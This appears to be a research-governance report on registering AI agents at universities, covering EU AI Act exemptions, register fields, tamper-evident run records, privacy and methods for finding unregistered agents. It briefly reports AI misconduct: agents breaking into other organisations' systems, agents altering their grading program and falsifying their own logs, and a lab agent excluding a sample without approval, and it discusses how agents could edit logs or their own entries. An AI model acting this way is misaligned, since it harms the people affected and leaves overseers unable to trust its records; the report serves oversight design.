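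The federal treatment of research is a poor model for research institutions, because copying it would leave out many of the agents their registers are meant to record. Federal agencies can omit AI used for basic or applied research, with three exceptions: research to develop a particular application for the agency, AI that already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, and AI with an approved agreement to move into operations. At a federal laboratory, the genomics agent would probably need no entry. The exclusion is also hard to apply consistently. FedScoop calls research and development a "murky area", and NASA's total jumped when its reporting of research changed, as at least one other agency's had before.

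### The research exemptions in the EU AI Act

A European laboratory might leave an agent off its register because it believes the EU AI Act exempts research. The Act has two relevant exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models built and brought into use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system before anyone puts it on the market or into service. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) points out that the second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

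This year's amendments to the Act kept both exemptions. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on July 27. The text in AI Act Explorer's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaces paragraphs 2 and 7 of Article 2 and adds a paragraph 13, but does not change paragraphs 6 and 8. The amendments also delay the rules for high-risk systems. According to the Council of the European Union, those rules will apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products.

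The exemption for scientific research covers only some of the AI systems used in research. According to Recital 25, an explanatory passage reproduced by AI Act Explorer, the rest stay subject to the Act. A commercial coding assistant, for example, is not exempt just because a biologist uses it. The genomics agent is more likely to qualify if the laboratory built it only for research, but it runs on a general-purpose model. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, treats this combination as an open question. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", so it might exempt a purpose-built system even when the model inside it is not exempt.

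The meaning of "scientific" is also unsettled. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that the Act treats product-oriented research separately. He borrows the distinction from EU chemicals law, where scientific research is done under controlled conditions and in small quantities, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, an AI company's study of why a small model deceives people might be exempt, but an agent that improves the company's next product would not be. The analogy is contestable because, as Pistillo acknowledges in a footnote, EU data-protection law describes scientific research broadly and includes technological development and privately funded work. A court that followed that description could exempt much more.

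The question now has practical consequences for AI developers. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were under scrutiny after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open before the end of the month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

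Universities are unsure how the AI Act's two research exemptions apply. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a copy of a Commission statement, records requests for clearer guidance on both, especially for pre-clinical research and product development. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that a demonstration on a website can count as an AI system. Even then, most of the Act's duties concern prohibited uses, high-risk systems and general-purpose models, so an ordinary laboratory agent may face few of them.

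An exemption from the Act is a bad reason to leave an agent off the register. If a hospital started using the genomics agent's results to choose treatments, research would no longer be the agent's sole purpose, and the university could notice the change only if it knew the agent existed. Similarly, providers who conclude that a system on the Act's high-risk list poses no significant risk must still register it in the Act's public database, although the European Union has simplified what they have to submit.

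### Six hard cases

*A coding assistant that asks before each command* is not an agent under the definition used here, or under Stanford's. It may well qualify for the Agent Index, which accepts systems that plan and carry out work jointly with the user. However, many assistants have a setting that lets them act without asking, and a researcher who has already approved dozens of commands has good reason to use it. One general entry could cover the assistant across the campus, with a separate entry for anyone who lets it act alone.

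*An agent that exists for ten minutes* fails only the persistence test. If the same agent starts every night on a schedule, it runs for about 60 hours a year and needs an entry. If the postdoc writes an agent for one job and then deletes it, filling in a 15-minute form would take longer than the run. The laboratory could keep a standing entry for one-off agents that work only in named folders and cannot send anything outside. A one-off agent that needed wider access would get its own entry.

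An orchestrator that starts 200 sub-agents should have one entry, since most separate entries would describe sub-agents that no longer exist. The entry needs to give the sub-agents' combined permissions and a limit on how many can run at once. But if a sub-agent schedules itself to keep running after the orchestrator stops, it needs its own entry.

*An agent feature that a vendor adds to licensed software* is harder to notice. Suppose an overnight update lets an electronic lab notebook reorder supplies. Nobody at the university built or bought an agent, so a form attached to purchasing would miss it. Stanford University expressly covers AI features added after the original purchase, and OMB's rules cover embedded AI. The person who manages the licence is the natural owner, and one entry is enough unless some laboratories give the feature wider access.

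*A student's personal agent that uses laboratory data* needs an entry if the test is whose data it reads, but not if the test is who owns the software. Stanford's position depends on the data and on how one reads its limit to systems "within the University's control". The university should register only the agent's connection to the laboratory's data, because the student's private uses of the agent, such as booking holidays, are none of its business.

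A collaborator's agent hosted at another institution may connect to the university's data through a guest account. The university can't inspect the whole agent, and each institution may assume that the other has registered it. The host should register the agent, and the university should register the access it has granted, naming a local owner and an end date. If the collaborator only sends finished results, the university has granted no access and has nothing to register, but somebody should still check the results.

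### One entry for each configuration

A workable rule is to register any agent that can take several steps without a person approving each one and that uses the institution's data, accounts, money or equipment. The agent gets one entry for each persistent configuration, meaning the saved combination of owner, purpose and permissions from which its runs start. Details of each run go into the run records.

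The genomics agent therefore keeps one entry however often it runs. If its supplier updates the model, the owner amends the entry. If a second laboratory copies the agent and gives it access to different data, the copy needs a new entry because its owner and permissions are different. By this rule, the register at the university with the forty laboratories is 75% complete. A parent or standing entry covers sub-agents and one-off agents as long as they stay within its permissions.

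The rule works badly for general-purpose assistants. A researcher may give the same assistant a new goal every day, so the purpose in its entry becomes "research support", which is accurate, but a reviewer learns almost nothing from it. Owners could also save work by putting everything a laboratory does under one entry with very wide permissions. The institution could refuse any entry that combines, for example, access to patient data with permission to send email, unless the owner explains why one agent needs both.

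Some agents keep a memory between runs or rewrite their own instructions, so their behaviour can change while their recorded owner, purpose and permissions stay the same. Nothing then prompts the owner to amend the entry, and the change would show only in the run records.

The rule can also miss what separately registered agents do together. Two laboratories may each accurately register an agent that writes to the same shared folder, but neither entry would show that one agent can pass instructions to the other through that folder. A register of 200 agents has 19,900 possible pairs. Software could search them for risky combinations, but only if every entry describes permissions in the same terms.

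## What the register should record

Every field in an entry takes time to fill in and keep current, so it should answer a question that the institution will probably need to ask, such as whom to phone when an agent misbehaves at night or which papers relied on a faulty model. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that governing agents requires knowing "where, why, how, and by whom" they are used. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), Elsayed and Jones interviewed ten specialists in AI governance, mostly about large companies. Nearly all wanted an inventory showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. Ten people is a small sample, and both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells governance software.

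### Four proposals compared

Stanford University's AI System Record starts as the registration form and stays with a system until it is retired. The framework does not list the record's fields, but the steps it describes imply many of them. The person deploying a system assigns its risk tier and agent category, tags it as administrative, research, teaching or other, and documents a tested way to stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for an owner, a one-line purpose, minimal permissions and an expiry date.

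A longer list comes from finance, where *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) proposes nine elements for banks that use groups of agents. All three researchers work at Santander's AI laboratory, but their research proposal does not describe the bank's practice. Only one element is a register, which holds each agent's identity, version, owner, purpose, model lineage and deployment context. A separate matrix sets out what each agent may do, and a graph shows which agents share tools, data or instructions. The other six elements are rules and controls, such as monitoring software and exercises that keep human overseers in practice, so they would not be fields in a register entry.

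The UK government's *Integrated Agents* is a short note on automation tools that staff configure themselves. It recommends that a manager approve each tool in writing and that the tool then be entered in an inventory with "a detailed description of its behaviours", so that administrators know exactly what it does. This works for a tool that files the same report every Friday, but an agent chooses its own steps, so nobody can describe exactly what it will do. The nearest substitute is a list of what it is able to do.

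| Field | Stanford University | Rosenbacke and colleagues | de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues | *Integrated Agents* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only an approving manager |
| Purpose | Yes | One line, in the owner's words | Yes | Description of behaviours |
| Model version | In the logs | No | Yes | No |
| Permissions | Yes | Yes | In a separate matrix | No |
| Links to other agents | Partly | No | In a separate graph | No |
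| Risk tier | Yes | No | No | No |
| Expiry date | No | Yes | No | No |
| How to stop it | Yes, after a test | Stops at expiry | In a separate policy | No |

None of the four includes an agent's research project, funder or ethics approval in the register, or the papers that relied on the agent. A research institution has to add these itself.

Technical registries leave out even more. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025), which compares five of them, notes that the earliest kind commonly lists an agent's name, network address and basic capabilities. These details are enough for one program to find another, but a university that relied on them would not know whom to contact about an agent.

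### What each field is for

Someone who finds a strange command in a log needs to trace the account that issued it to a person. Each entry should therefore give the agent's identifier, account, owner and a deputy. At Stanford University, logs must connect each action to the agent, the person accountable for it, and the versions of the model and prompt in use. The operational owner or the security office must be able to revoke the agent's identity in a single step.

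Stanford's individual agents run under their users' logins. If the genomics agent did so, the logs would show its commands as the postdoc's, and revoking its access would lock her out too. It is therefore better to give even a small agent its own account. Stanford also accepts a team as owner. A team remains when one person leaves, but each member can assume that someone else is responsible for the agent, so a named owner with a deputy seems safer.

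The recorded purpose lets a reviewer judge whether the agent is doing what it is meant to do. "Compare gene activity in mouse tissue" is specific enough to show that an agent opening patient files has gone beyond its purpose. Elsayed and Jones propose an Agent Card, a label that gives basic facts about each agent and lists its expected behaviours. If the genomics agent's card had included "asks before excluding a sample", the exclusion of sample 7 would have broken a written rule.

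When a supplier reports a fault, the version fields show which agents to check. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, asks researchers to report the exact model version, the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) and the sampling settings, which affect how much the model's answers vary. For a model that researchers reach over the internet, she also asks for the address and the date of access, because suppliers can change these models without telling users.

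The register has to keep old versions of each entry, because the current one may not describe the agent as it was when it produced earlier results. *AgentHub* (2025), a prototype registry, stores each version of an agent's description as an unalterable snapshot and keeps details that change, such as the agent's status, separately. It identifies each snapshot by a hash, a short code computed from the contents. Anyone can check whether a snapshot has been altered by recomputing its hash, since changing even one word produces a different code.

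The permissions field should show what the agent can actually do, which is often more than its owner intended. Elsayed and Jones's interviewees worried about agents that inherit all of their creator's access. One, who works in healthcare, explained that a colleague with no right to see patient records can see them through an agent built by someone who has access. Software can reduce this risk by comparing the entry with the agent's real permissions in the account system. The data field should list the datasets that the agent may read or change, how sensitive they are, and any conditions on their use, such as patients' consent to research on one disease only.

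A record of each agent's links to other agents helps responders judge how far a failure could spread. One of Elsayed and Jones's interviewees wanted a map showing the agents an application connects to, the agents those connect to, and so on. Owners can list only the links they know about. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent, and Stanford University still treats the identity of agents that call one another as an open issue. Stanford suggests that the agent receiving a call should log which agent made it.

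The project, funder and approvals show whether anyone has authorised the work. The register should hold only the reference number and end date of an ethics or biosafety approval, since the committee is responsible for the decision itself. These fields are especially useful when compared with the agent's permissions. If somebody gives the genomics agent access to human tumour samples while its ethics field still reads "none", software can flag the mismatch that night.

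Each entry should record the agent's risk tier and the reason for it, so that a reviewer can disagree with it. Stanford University's *Know Your Risks* puts read-only agents that handle low-risk data in the low tier. It puts an agent in the high tier if the agent handles sensitive data, works across the university's main systems without human oversight, or can do things that are hard to reverse. Each tier applies to systems with "any of the following" features, so an agent that only searches patient records seems to fit both the low tier (it is read-only) and the high tier (it handles health data). In such cases, the entry should use the higher tier. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues similarly warn against letting a low score on one kind of risk cancel out a high score on another, such as the power to make payments.

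The results field lists the papers, datasets and grant applications that relied on the agent. The incidents field gives the date of each failure or near miss and a link to the details. Stanford University sends an agent back for reclassification when an incident reveals a previously unknown risk.

The last-review date shows how far to trust the rest of the entry. An agent that everyone has forgotten will stop on its expiry date. The entry must also record how to stop the agent before then, who may do so, and when somebody last tested the method. On a cluster, ending the agent's session may leave dozens of its jobs in the queue, so the instructions must cover those too.

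### A short entry and a full one

Nine fields are enough for a low-risk agent: its identifier and account, owner, purpose, model versions, permissions, risk tier, expiry date, stopping method, and the location of its run records. This is slightly more than Rosenbacke and colleagues request. The account and the location of the run records link the entry to the logs, the model versions make a recall possible, and the risk tier determines whether the agent needs a full entry.

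Software can fill in several of the nine. Elsayed and Jones want governance platforms to generate Agent Cards from the systems where the agents run, which would also keep the details current. The owner still has to write down what the agent is for, because software can only report what the agent is able to do.

The following full entry for the genomics agent is invented. It shows how the entry might look in December 2026, before any human samples arrive. The first nine rows are the short entry.

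| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and account | AG-0147; its own cluster account, agent-0147; active since 12 January 2026 |
| Owner | Helen Marsh, head of the laboratory; deputy: Tom Reyes, data manager |
| Purpose | Compare gene activity in treated and untreated mouse tissue |
| Model versions | Model A 3.3 or Model B 1.4, whichever is free. Earlier: Model A 3.1 (to 1 March), Model A 3.2 (2 March to 9 June) |
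| Permissions | Read the mouse-sequencing folder; write to its own results folder; run code; submit up to 40 cluster jobs at once. No email, no uploads, no deletion |
| Risk tier | Moderate: runs code and writes files, but handles no personal data |
| Expiry date | 31 January 2027 |
| How to stop it | Suspend agent-0147, then cancel its queued jobs. The owner, deputy or cluster operator may do this. Last test: 14 September 2026 |
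| Run records | Central log server, collection 0147 |
| Expected behaviour | Asks before excluding a sample or changing a label |
| Prompt and software | System prompt 6; analysis environment 2026-02; previous versions on file |
| Data | RNA sequencing from the laboratory's own mice; low sensitivity |
| Links to other agents | May start three sub-agents with the same permissions; reads files from the sequencing facility's transfer agent |
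| Projects and funder | Three projects on one grant, with the grant number |
| Approvals | Animal study: reference number, ends 30 June 2027. Human ethics: none. Biosafety: not applicable, operates no equipment |
| Results | Four papers (two published, two under review); one grant application |
| Incidents | 9 February 2026: excluded sample 7 without approval. Owner restored the sample and added the expected behaviour above |
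| Last review | 14 September 2026, by the research computing office |

The exclusion of sample 7 is in the entry only because a colleague found it in a run record and reported it.

### Which papers are affected?

Suppose the supplier announces in mid-December that Model A 3.2 sometimes swapped sample labels. A search of the register's current and past versions finds eleven agents that used the model, and the security office writes to their owners, including Helen Marsh.

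The entry for Marsh's agent lists four papers and a grant application. All five could be affected, but the entry shows that the agent used Model A 3.2 only from March 2 to June 9. The log server has 240 runs from those weeks, and in 130 of them the agent used Model A 3.2 instead of Model B. Files from those 130 runs went into one published paper and one paper under review, so Marsh can rule out the other two papers and the grant application. The remaining two papers may still be correct, but somebody has to check the labels in each analysis to find out.

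The last step, from runs to papers, works only if each results file identifies the run that produced it. *Symposium* (Pratt, 2026) builds this requirement into a publication record for research communities that use agents. An agent publishes each analysis as a separate item, and any output it publishes from that analysis must have a "produced by" link to the analysis. One of Pratt's examples, processing RNA data into a table of gene activity, is close to what the genomics agent does. All links in Symposium point to earlier items, so to find everything that relied on a faulty analysis, somebody has to search the record for items that cite it. Mo wants software to run this search automatically when an item changes and flag everything that relied on that item for review.

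Nobody can alter or delete a published item in Symposium. A corrected gene list is a new item that names the list it "supersedes" and explains why. The old list stays, so a paper that cited it still points to the data it used. If a laboratory overwrote the file instead, the paper would appear to have used the corrected list.

The chain of records linking a result to an agent breaks when a postdoc pastes 212 gene names into a spreadsheet and emails it to a co-author. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that hides a statistical signal in a model's wording so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which passage. With all agent identifiers removed, its attributions were only about 21% to 24% correct, compared with at most about 4% for the other methods tested. The method would not help with the gene list, because the list came from a statistics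 program and contains none of the model's wording.

### What a run record should contain

Nian and colleagues set five conditions that records must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. In the case of sample 7, they would work as follows:

1. *Action recoverability.* The record shows the command that excluded the file, its exact settings and what it returned. A line reading "file operation completed" would not be enough.
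2. *Lifecycle coverage.* It includes retries, refusals and approvals. If the agent first compared all twelve mice, found 90 genes, and only then dropped sample 7 to get 212, a record of the final comparison alone would hide this.
3. *Policy checkability.* It contains what an auditor needs to decide whether the agent followed a rule.
4. *Responsibility attribution.* It traces the action back from the tool, through any sub-agent, to the agent and the person who set the goal.
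5. *Evidence integrity.* The auditor can tell whether anyone has altered it.

The paper states one consequence of the third condition as a small theorem. If a rule requires a certain set of fields, and one of them is missing from every step that could help to decide whether the agent followed the rule, the verdict is "undecidable", however many events the system has logged. For example, a laboratory may require approval before anyone excludes a sample, but if its logs have no field for approvals, 900 run records can't show whether the agent ever complied. It is therefore best to write the rules before designing the logs.

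The paper grades the integrity of records from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change a record unnoticed. Level 1 records are append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder them. At level 2, each record includes a hash that depends on the previous hash, so altering a record breaks the chain. Level 3 adds digital signatures, which let an outsider check the records without trusting the system that holds them.

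Logging at level 3 does not have to slow an agent much. In one test, a program that checked and recorded each tool call added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. The researchers built the program they tested, and it did not record the full chain of responsibility when one agent delegated to another. They have not yet shown a complete audit of one working system that meets all five conditions.

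Scientific records need further details. When a model decides which way an analysis goes, *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) recommends recording the model's exact input, how far the data had been processed, any confidence estimate, the decision rule and the action that followed. *PROV-AGENT* (2025), from Oak Ridge and Argonne National Laboratories, links agents' prompts, responses and decisions to the rest of a computing workflow. It extends PROV, a web standard for describing where data came from. These links let a reader trace a gene list back to the agent's decision about sample 7 without searching through a separate chat log.

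In *Inspectable AI for Science*, Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026) treat an AI system as a research object, meaning that researchers package the records of its use with a study's data and code. At a minimum, the package contains the model version, settings, prompts, outputs and a trace of human edits. Without that trace, nobody can tell whether the agent or a researcher removed a sample. A one-page card summarises the package for readers who do not want to open the logs. The package shows what happened, but a rerun may not match it because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Binkyte and colleagues have demonstrated the approach only on writing a literature review.

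They would leave exploratory uses out and record only interactions that materially influence the results. This would save a lot of work, but it's hard to know in advance which ones will. An agent might try forty analyses and report the one that worked, and a reader would most need to see the other thirty-nine. Mo cites an evaluation of two automated research systems that found this kind of selection and other faults that are easy to miss in the finished paper. The evaluators needed the logs and code to detect them. It seems safer to record every run automatically and decide later which records to keep.

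Some of Elsayed and Jones's interviewees also value the agent's written reasoning, which they describe as a "gold-mine" for finding faults. Mo cautions that a model's explanations may not reflect how it reached its answer. Reviewers can use the reasoning to decide where to look, but the tool calls are better evidence of what the agent did.

### Why the agent must not write its own record

Rosenbacke and colleagues insist that an agent's actions should be recorded by the system monitoring it, "never the agent itself". They compare this with the rule that traders do not settle their own trades. In the July 2026 incident, some of OpenAI's agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. An honest agent can also leave things out. The genomics agent, if asked to summarise its run, might not mention that it excluded sample 7, because it had treated the exclusion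 as routine cleaning.

The harness is a natural place to record what an agent does, since every tool call is supposed to pass through it. But if the harness runs on a laptop where the agent can execute any command, the agent may be able to edit the log or the harness itself. The harness should therefore send each record straight to another machine on which the agent's account cannot change anything, and the signing key must stay out of the agent's reach. A valid signature shows only that a record has not changed since the harness made it. An agent that bypasses the harness leaves no record there, so the institution also needs to compare the run records with its network and cluster logs.

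Symposium does not solve this problem, because agents write most of what appears in its permanent history. Pratt makes them fill in fields such as their assumptions and reasons, but acknowledges that software can only check that they have written something. If an agent publishes a false account of an analysis, that account stays in the history. Symposium is a good way to keep scientific claims and their evidence, but the institution still needs an independent record of the agents' actions.

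The same separation should apply to entries. An agent could usefully draft its own entry or report that its model has changed, but if it could edit the permissions or expiry fields, it could extend its own authority.

### How long to keep the records

When Stanford University retires a departmental or public-facing agent, somebody must keep its audit logs and add a final note to its record. The framework sets no retention period, except that owners of public-facing agents must keep records for as long as regulations require. It does not mention keeping logs for individual agents. If the postdoc was the only person who used the genomics agent, its run records could disappear when she left, even if a published paper depended on them.

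The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs those systems generate automatically for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise (Articles 19 and 26). The genomics agent is probably not a high-risk system, and six months would be too short for most research anyway. In the example above, the last run with the faulty model was on June 9 and the supplier announced the fault in mid-December, so a university that deleted its logs after six months would already have lost every record it needed.

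A better rule would be to keep the run records behind a published result for as long as the institution keeps the data behind that result. The institution could delete other run records after a year or two, once the project has decided what to publish. Entries are small, so the institution can keep them indefinitely, with their old versions. Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle for an agent like this one. If each run record takes up 5 megabytes, a year's worth comes to 4.5 gigabytes.

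### Privacy, and who may see what

Besides commands, run records show what a researcher asked, when she was working and which ideas she abandoned, and they may include passages from patients' files. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with data-protection rules that limit collection to what is necessary. They mention redaction and selective recording as possible remedies, but have not established which would preserve enough evidence for an audit.

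Run records can point to patient data without copying it. Binkyte and colleagues replaced sensitive transcripts with hashes, which someone who holds the original can use to confirm that it has not changed. A plain hash is poor protection for something short, such as a patient number, because anyone can compute the hashes of all possible numbers and look for a match. Permanent records also make it hard to honour a patient's request for deletion. The institution could keep personal details in a separate store and put only a protected hash in the permanent record. Deleting the details would leave the chain of records intact, although an auditor could no longer read them.

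Stanford University's disclosure rules become stricter as risk increases. For a low-risk system, staff may tell the public which approved tools they use and what those tools can generally do. For a moderate-risk system, they may disclose that it exists, its general purpose, the broad categories of data, and that someone has reviewed it. For a high-risk system, they may disclose only that it exists, and only where the law or a disclosure duty requires it. Regulators and auditors can see more, as the law requires.

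This makes sense for security, but it could prevent other scientists from checking a result. If the genomics agent analysed patients' tumours, it would probably be high-risk, and the rules would forbid publishing its model version, one of the first things Mo wants a paper to report. The framework avoids a direct conflict by leaving disclosure in scholarly publications to journals, funders and the university's research policy. A university that adopts the tiers should also include this exception.

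Which parts of the register staff can see can depend on their jobs. All staff could see an agent's identifier, owner and general purpose, so that anyone who notices a problem knows whom to contact. Security staff also need to see its permissions, links and stopping method, while ethics and research-integrity staff need the fields on data, approvals and results. Binkyte and colleagues suggest a similar division for research records, in which a paper's reviewer might receive a summary of the settings and the hashes, and a trusted auditor might receive the redacted logs.

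Full run records need the tightest access limits. Apart from the owner and the people who use the agent, only someone with a stated reason, such as a review or an incident, should be able to open them. The log server should record each time someone does and show this to the people whose work the records contain. Otherwise a head of department could read a researcher's prompts without the researcher knowing, as the Colorado faculty feared administrators would do with their browsing histories.

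## Finding unregistered agents and measuring completeness

An institution learns about an agent when somebody reports it or notices a trace of it, such as an installed program, a login or a bill. Every search method misses some agents, so the institution can never be sure it has found them all. It can estimate how many it has missed by comparing two lists it made in different ways.

### Asking people

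Self-declaration is the cheapest and most common method. The US Department of Energy, which has 17 national laboratories, collects information on its AI uses this way once a year. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025), every part of the department must respond through an online tool that carries over the previous year's entries, checks for errors and sends each return to approvers. The central IT office runs webinars and office hours, then reviews the returns. These checks can't find an agent that nobody entered. An agent could also start in February and stop in October, between two annual collections.

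People often fail to declare something because they don't realise that the rule covers it. In *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, reports that this happened at the IRS, the US tax agency. Staff responsible for some missing entries knew about the AI rules but did not know that the rules applied to tools run by contractors. The officials in charge of one contract for checking taxpayers' identities had not known that the contractor used AI.

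Asking those officials "Do you use any AI agents?" on a form would fail. It might be better to ask whether any software changes files, sends messages, spends money or operates equipment while nobody is watching. The answers would also include some ordinary scripts, which the register's staff would have to remove.

### Lists kept by platforms

Companies that host agents keep their own lists. Google Cloud's Agent Registry automatically adds agents that run in environments it supports. Somebody has to add custom agents that run elsewhere by hand, so the registry still depends on self-declaration for those agents.

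An automatic list is probably the most accurate source a university can get for the agents on a given platform, because the platform needs a record of each agent to run it. But a university whose agents run on three platforms, a cluster and several hundred laptops would have to merge three lists and would still know nothing about the agents on the cluster or the laptops. AI developers run most of their own infrastructure, but they can have gaps too. METR reported in October 2026 that some of OpenAI's training runs had been outside its monitoring.

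### Scanning devices

Security software on a computer can look for known agent programs. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that organisations would be able to see which of their Windows devices were running OpenClaw, and to block common ways of running it. Its security product Defender now recognises a longer list of agents, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and about twenty other command-line tools, desktop programs and coding extensions. For supported agents, the scan can also find the settings that connect them to outside tools, which gives a first idea of what each agent can do.

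A scan of this kind misses any agent that isn't on the list. If the postdoc wrote the genomics agent herself in 300 lines of Python, it would look like any other Python program. The scan also misses most of the places where research happens. Microsoft's "Shadow AI" page, which covered only OpenClaw in its public preview, detects agents only on Windows devices that the organisation manages. That leaves out Linux clusters, most instruments and the private laptops that some of the Colorado professors had moved their work to.

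Scans produce false positives as well as false negatives. If a scan finds Claude Code on a student's laptop, someone still has to ask whether the student approves every command or lets it run all night.

### Network traffic

Most agents have to contact a model, which usually runs on a supplier's computers. Network logs show which machines on campus connect to those suppliers, when and how often. If a laboratory server makes 300 calls to a model between 2 and 3 a.m. every Monday, the calls are probably automated.

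The traffic could still come from a script that sends 300 abstracts for translation, and because it is encrypted, the logs can't show whether it does. The logs also contain no record of an agent that uses a downloaded model on the laboratory's own server, or one that works from somebody's home. If a vendor adds an agent to the electronic lab notebook, the agent contacts its model from the vendor's computers, and the university sees only ordinary visits to the notebook.

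This method comes closest to the surveillance that the Colorado faculty objected to. A university could reduce the intrusion by recording only the supplier's address, the time and the volume of traffic for each machine, and deleting these records after a few weeks.

### Accounts and keys

An agent needs permission to reach data and services, and granting permission leaves a record. Staff can look for service accounts (accounts that belong to a program, not a person), the keys that programs use to call a model, and outside applications that users have allowed into their email or files. They can then ask the owner of each what it is for. This search also finds accounts whose owners left the institution years ago.

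Agents are easiest to find when they have their own accounts, but many of those are already on the register because somebody had to request the account. An agent running under a postdoc's login is harder to spot. Unusual hours or a very high rate of commands might reveal it, but researchers also work odd hours and run scripts.

### Purchases and computing bills

Purchasing records should show which agents the institution pays for, but they can be hard to search. In the IRS audit, purchasing officials told GAO that contracts describe the result the agency wants and may never use the term "AI", so a keyword search can miss them. One official who had tested such searches still thought they were feasible. When the officials searched, they used terms from OMB's guidance without asking the agency's AI team for better ones. As of May 2025, they had no plans to review existing contracts, although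 they had software, listed in the AI inventory, that could use AI to search the full text of contracts.

A search of contracts will miss agents that people build for themselves. In Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 28% of the fully deployed federal AI uses with known origins came entirely from agencies' own staff. The share is likely higher in laboratories, where people write their own software. Licence counts don't help much either. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* comes with a separate list of estimated licences for common kinds of use, but 500 licences could mean 500 agents or none.

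Computing bills are more informative because they rise with use. An agent that calls a paid model every night adds a charge every night, and a cluster's accounts show who submitted each job. Free software running on a laboratory's own machine produces neither a charge nor an entry in the cluster's accounts.

### Registration as a condition of access

All the methods so far require the institution to look for agents. It can instead refuse to give an agent a cluster account, a model key or access to a dataset until the agent is in the register. This gives the owner a reason to register the agent, which an annual survey rarely does.

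This covers only what the institution controls, and people can get round it. A postdoc with one valid key can run three agents on it, or let an agent use her own login. She is more likely to do this if getting a key takes six weeks. The university could issue keys automatically as soon as the owner fills in the short entry's nine fields, and review the riskier agents afterwards. It could also compare each key's use with its entry, since a key registered for one weekly analysis should not be in use all day.

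For a research university, the cluster and the supply of model keys seem the best places to start, because the agents that can do the most tend to need one or the other. This is a judgement, since nobody seems to have tried all seven methods at one institution and published how many agents each one found.

### The US federal inventory

The best-documented register of AI is the inventory that US federal agencies publish every year. It covers NASA and the Department of Energy, including the department's laboratories, so it is the closest evidence on research institutions, although it counts uses of AI rather than agents. In 2025, 56 agencies submitted inventories with a total of 3,611 uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Brookings counts only 41 agencies for the same year, perhaps because the other 15 reported no uses.

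Reports of how fast the inventory grew also conflict. Government Executive reports a rise of 105% since 2024, whereas Brookings reports 69%, because the 2024 inventory has two totals. On December 17, 2024, one day after the deadline, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies. By January 23, it listed 2,133 uses from 41 agencies. The difference of 376 came from four agencies that reported late: the Department of Justice with 240 uses, Transportation with 66, Education with 54 and the National Credit Union Administration with 16. The higher total is the right comparison for 2025, so the rise was 69%.

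The late returns also raised the number of uses that affect people's rights or safety from 227 to 351, and all 124 additional uses came from Justice. The December inventory had 82% of the uses listed in January, but only 65% of those affecting rights or safety.

Even the 69% is a poor measure of how much more AI the agencies were using. The table gives the counts for the two agencies that do the most research of this kind, with figures for fiscal 2022 from GAO.

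| | Fiscal 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 390 | 18 | 425 |
| Energy | 117 | 79 | 340 |
| All reporting agencies | About 1,200 | 2,133 | 3,611 |

The near-total drop in NASA's AI inventory in 2024 and its rise in 2025 reflected changes in reporting more than changes in use. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (GAO, 2025) reports that officials at both agencies attributed the 2024 drop to a clarified definition of research and development, which is mostly exempt from the inventory. NASA attributed its 2025 rise to another change in reporting and told FedScoop that its actual use of AI had not changed much.

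NASA accounts for 407 of the 1,478 uses added to the inventory in 2025 (28%). Excluding NASA from both years lowers the rise from 69% to 51%. Excluding the Department of Energy as well lowers it to 40%, though it is only a guess that Energy's increase was also due to reporting. Some of the remaining growth must come from better reporting too, since nine agencies listed uses for the first time. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that the cause was "probably both and also NASA". Reporting therefore seems to explain at least a quarter of the growth, and could explain much more.

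None of these figures measures completeness, because nobody knows how many uses the agencies left out.

### What the auditors found

GAO's first broad audit, *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023), found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories of AI uses. Much of the problem was that agencies left fields blank, such as whether a use was in operation, and two inventories listed things that turned out not to be AI. An inventory with these faults could still list every use.

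Some uses were missing altogether. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, although the requirement dates from 2020. Its officials told GAO that poor documentation and staff turnover prevented them from determining why it had not published one earlier. ExecutiveGov reports that a senator asked the agency in 2024 why it had not reported uses it had already acknowledged in public, such as detecting fraud in loan programmes.

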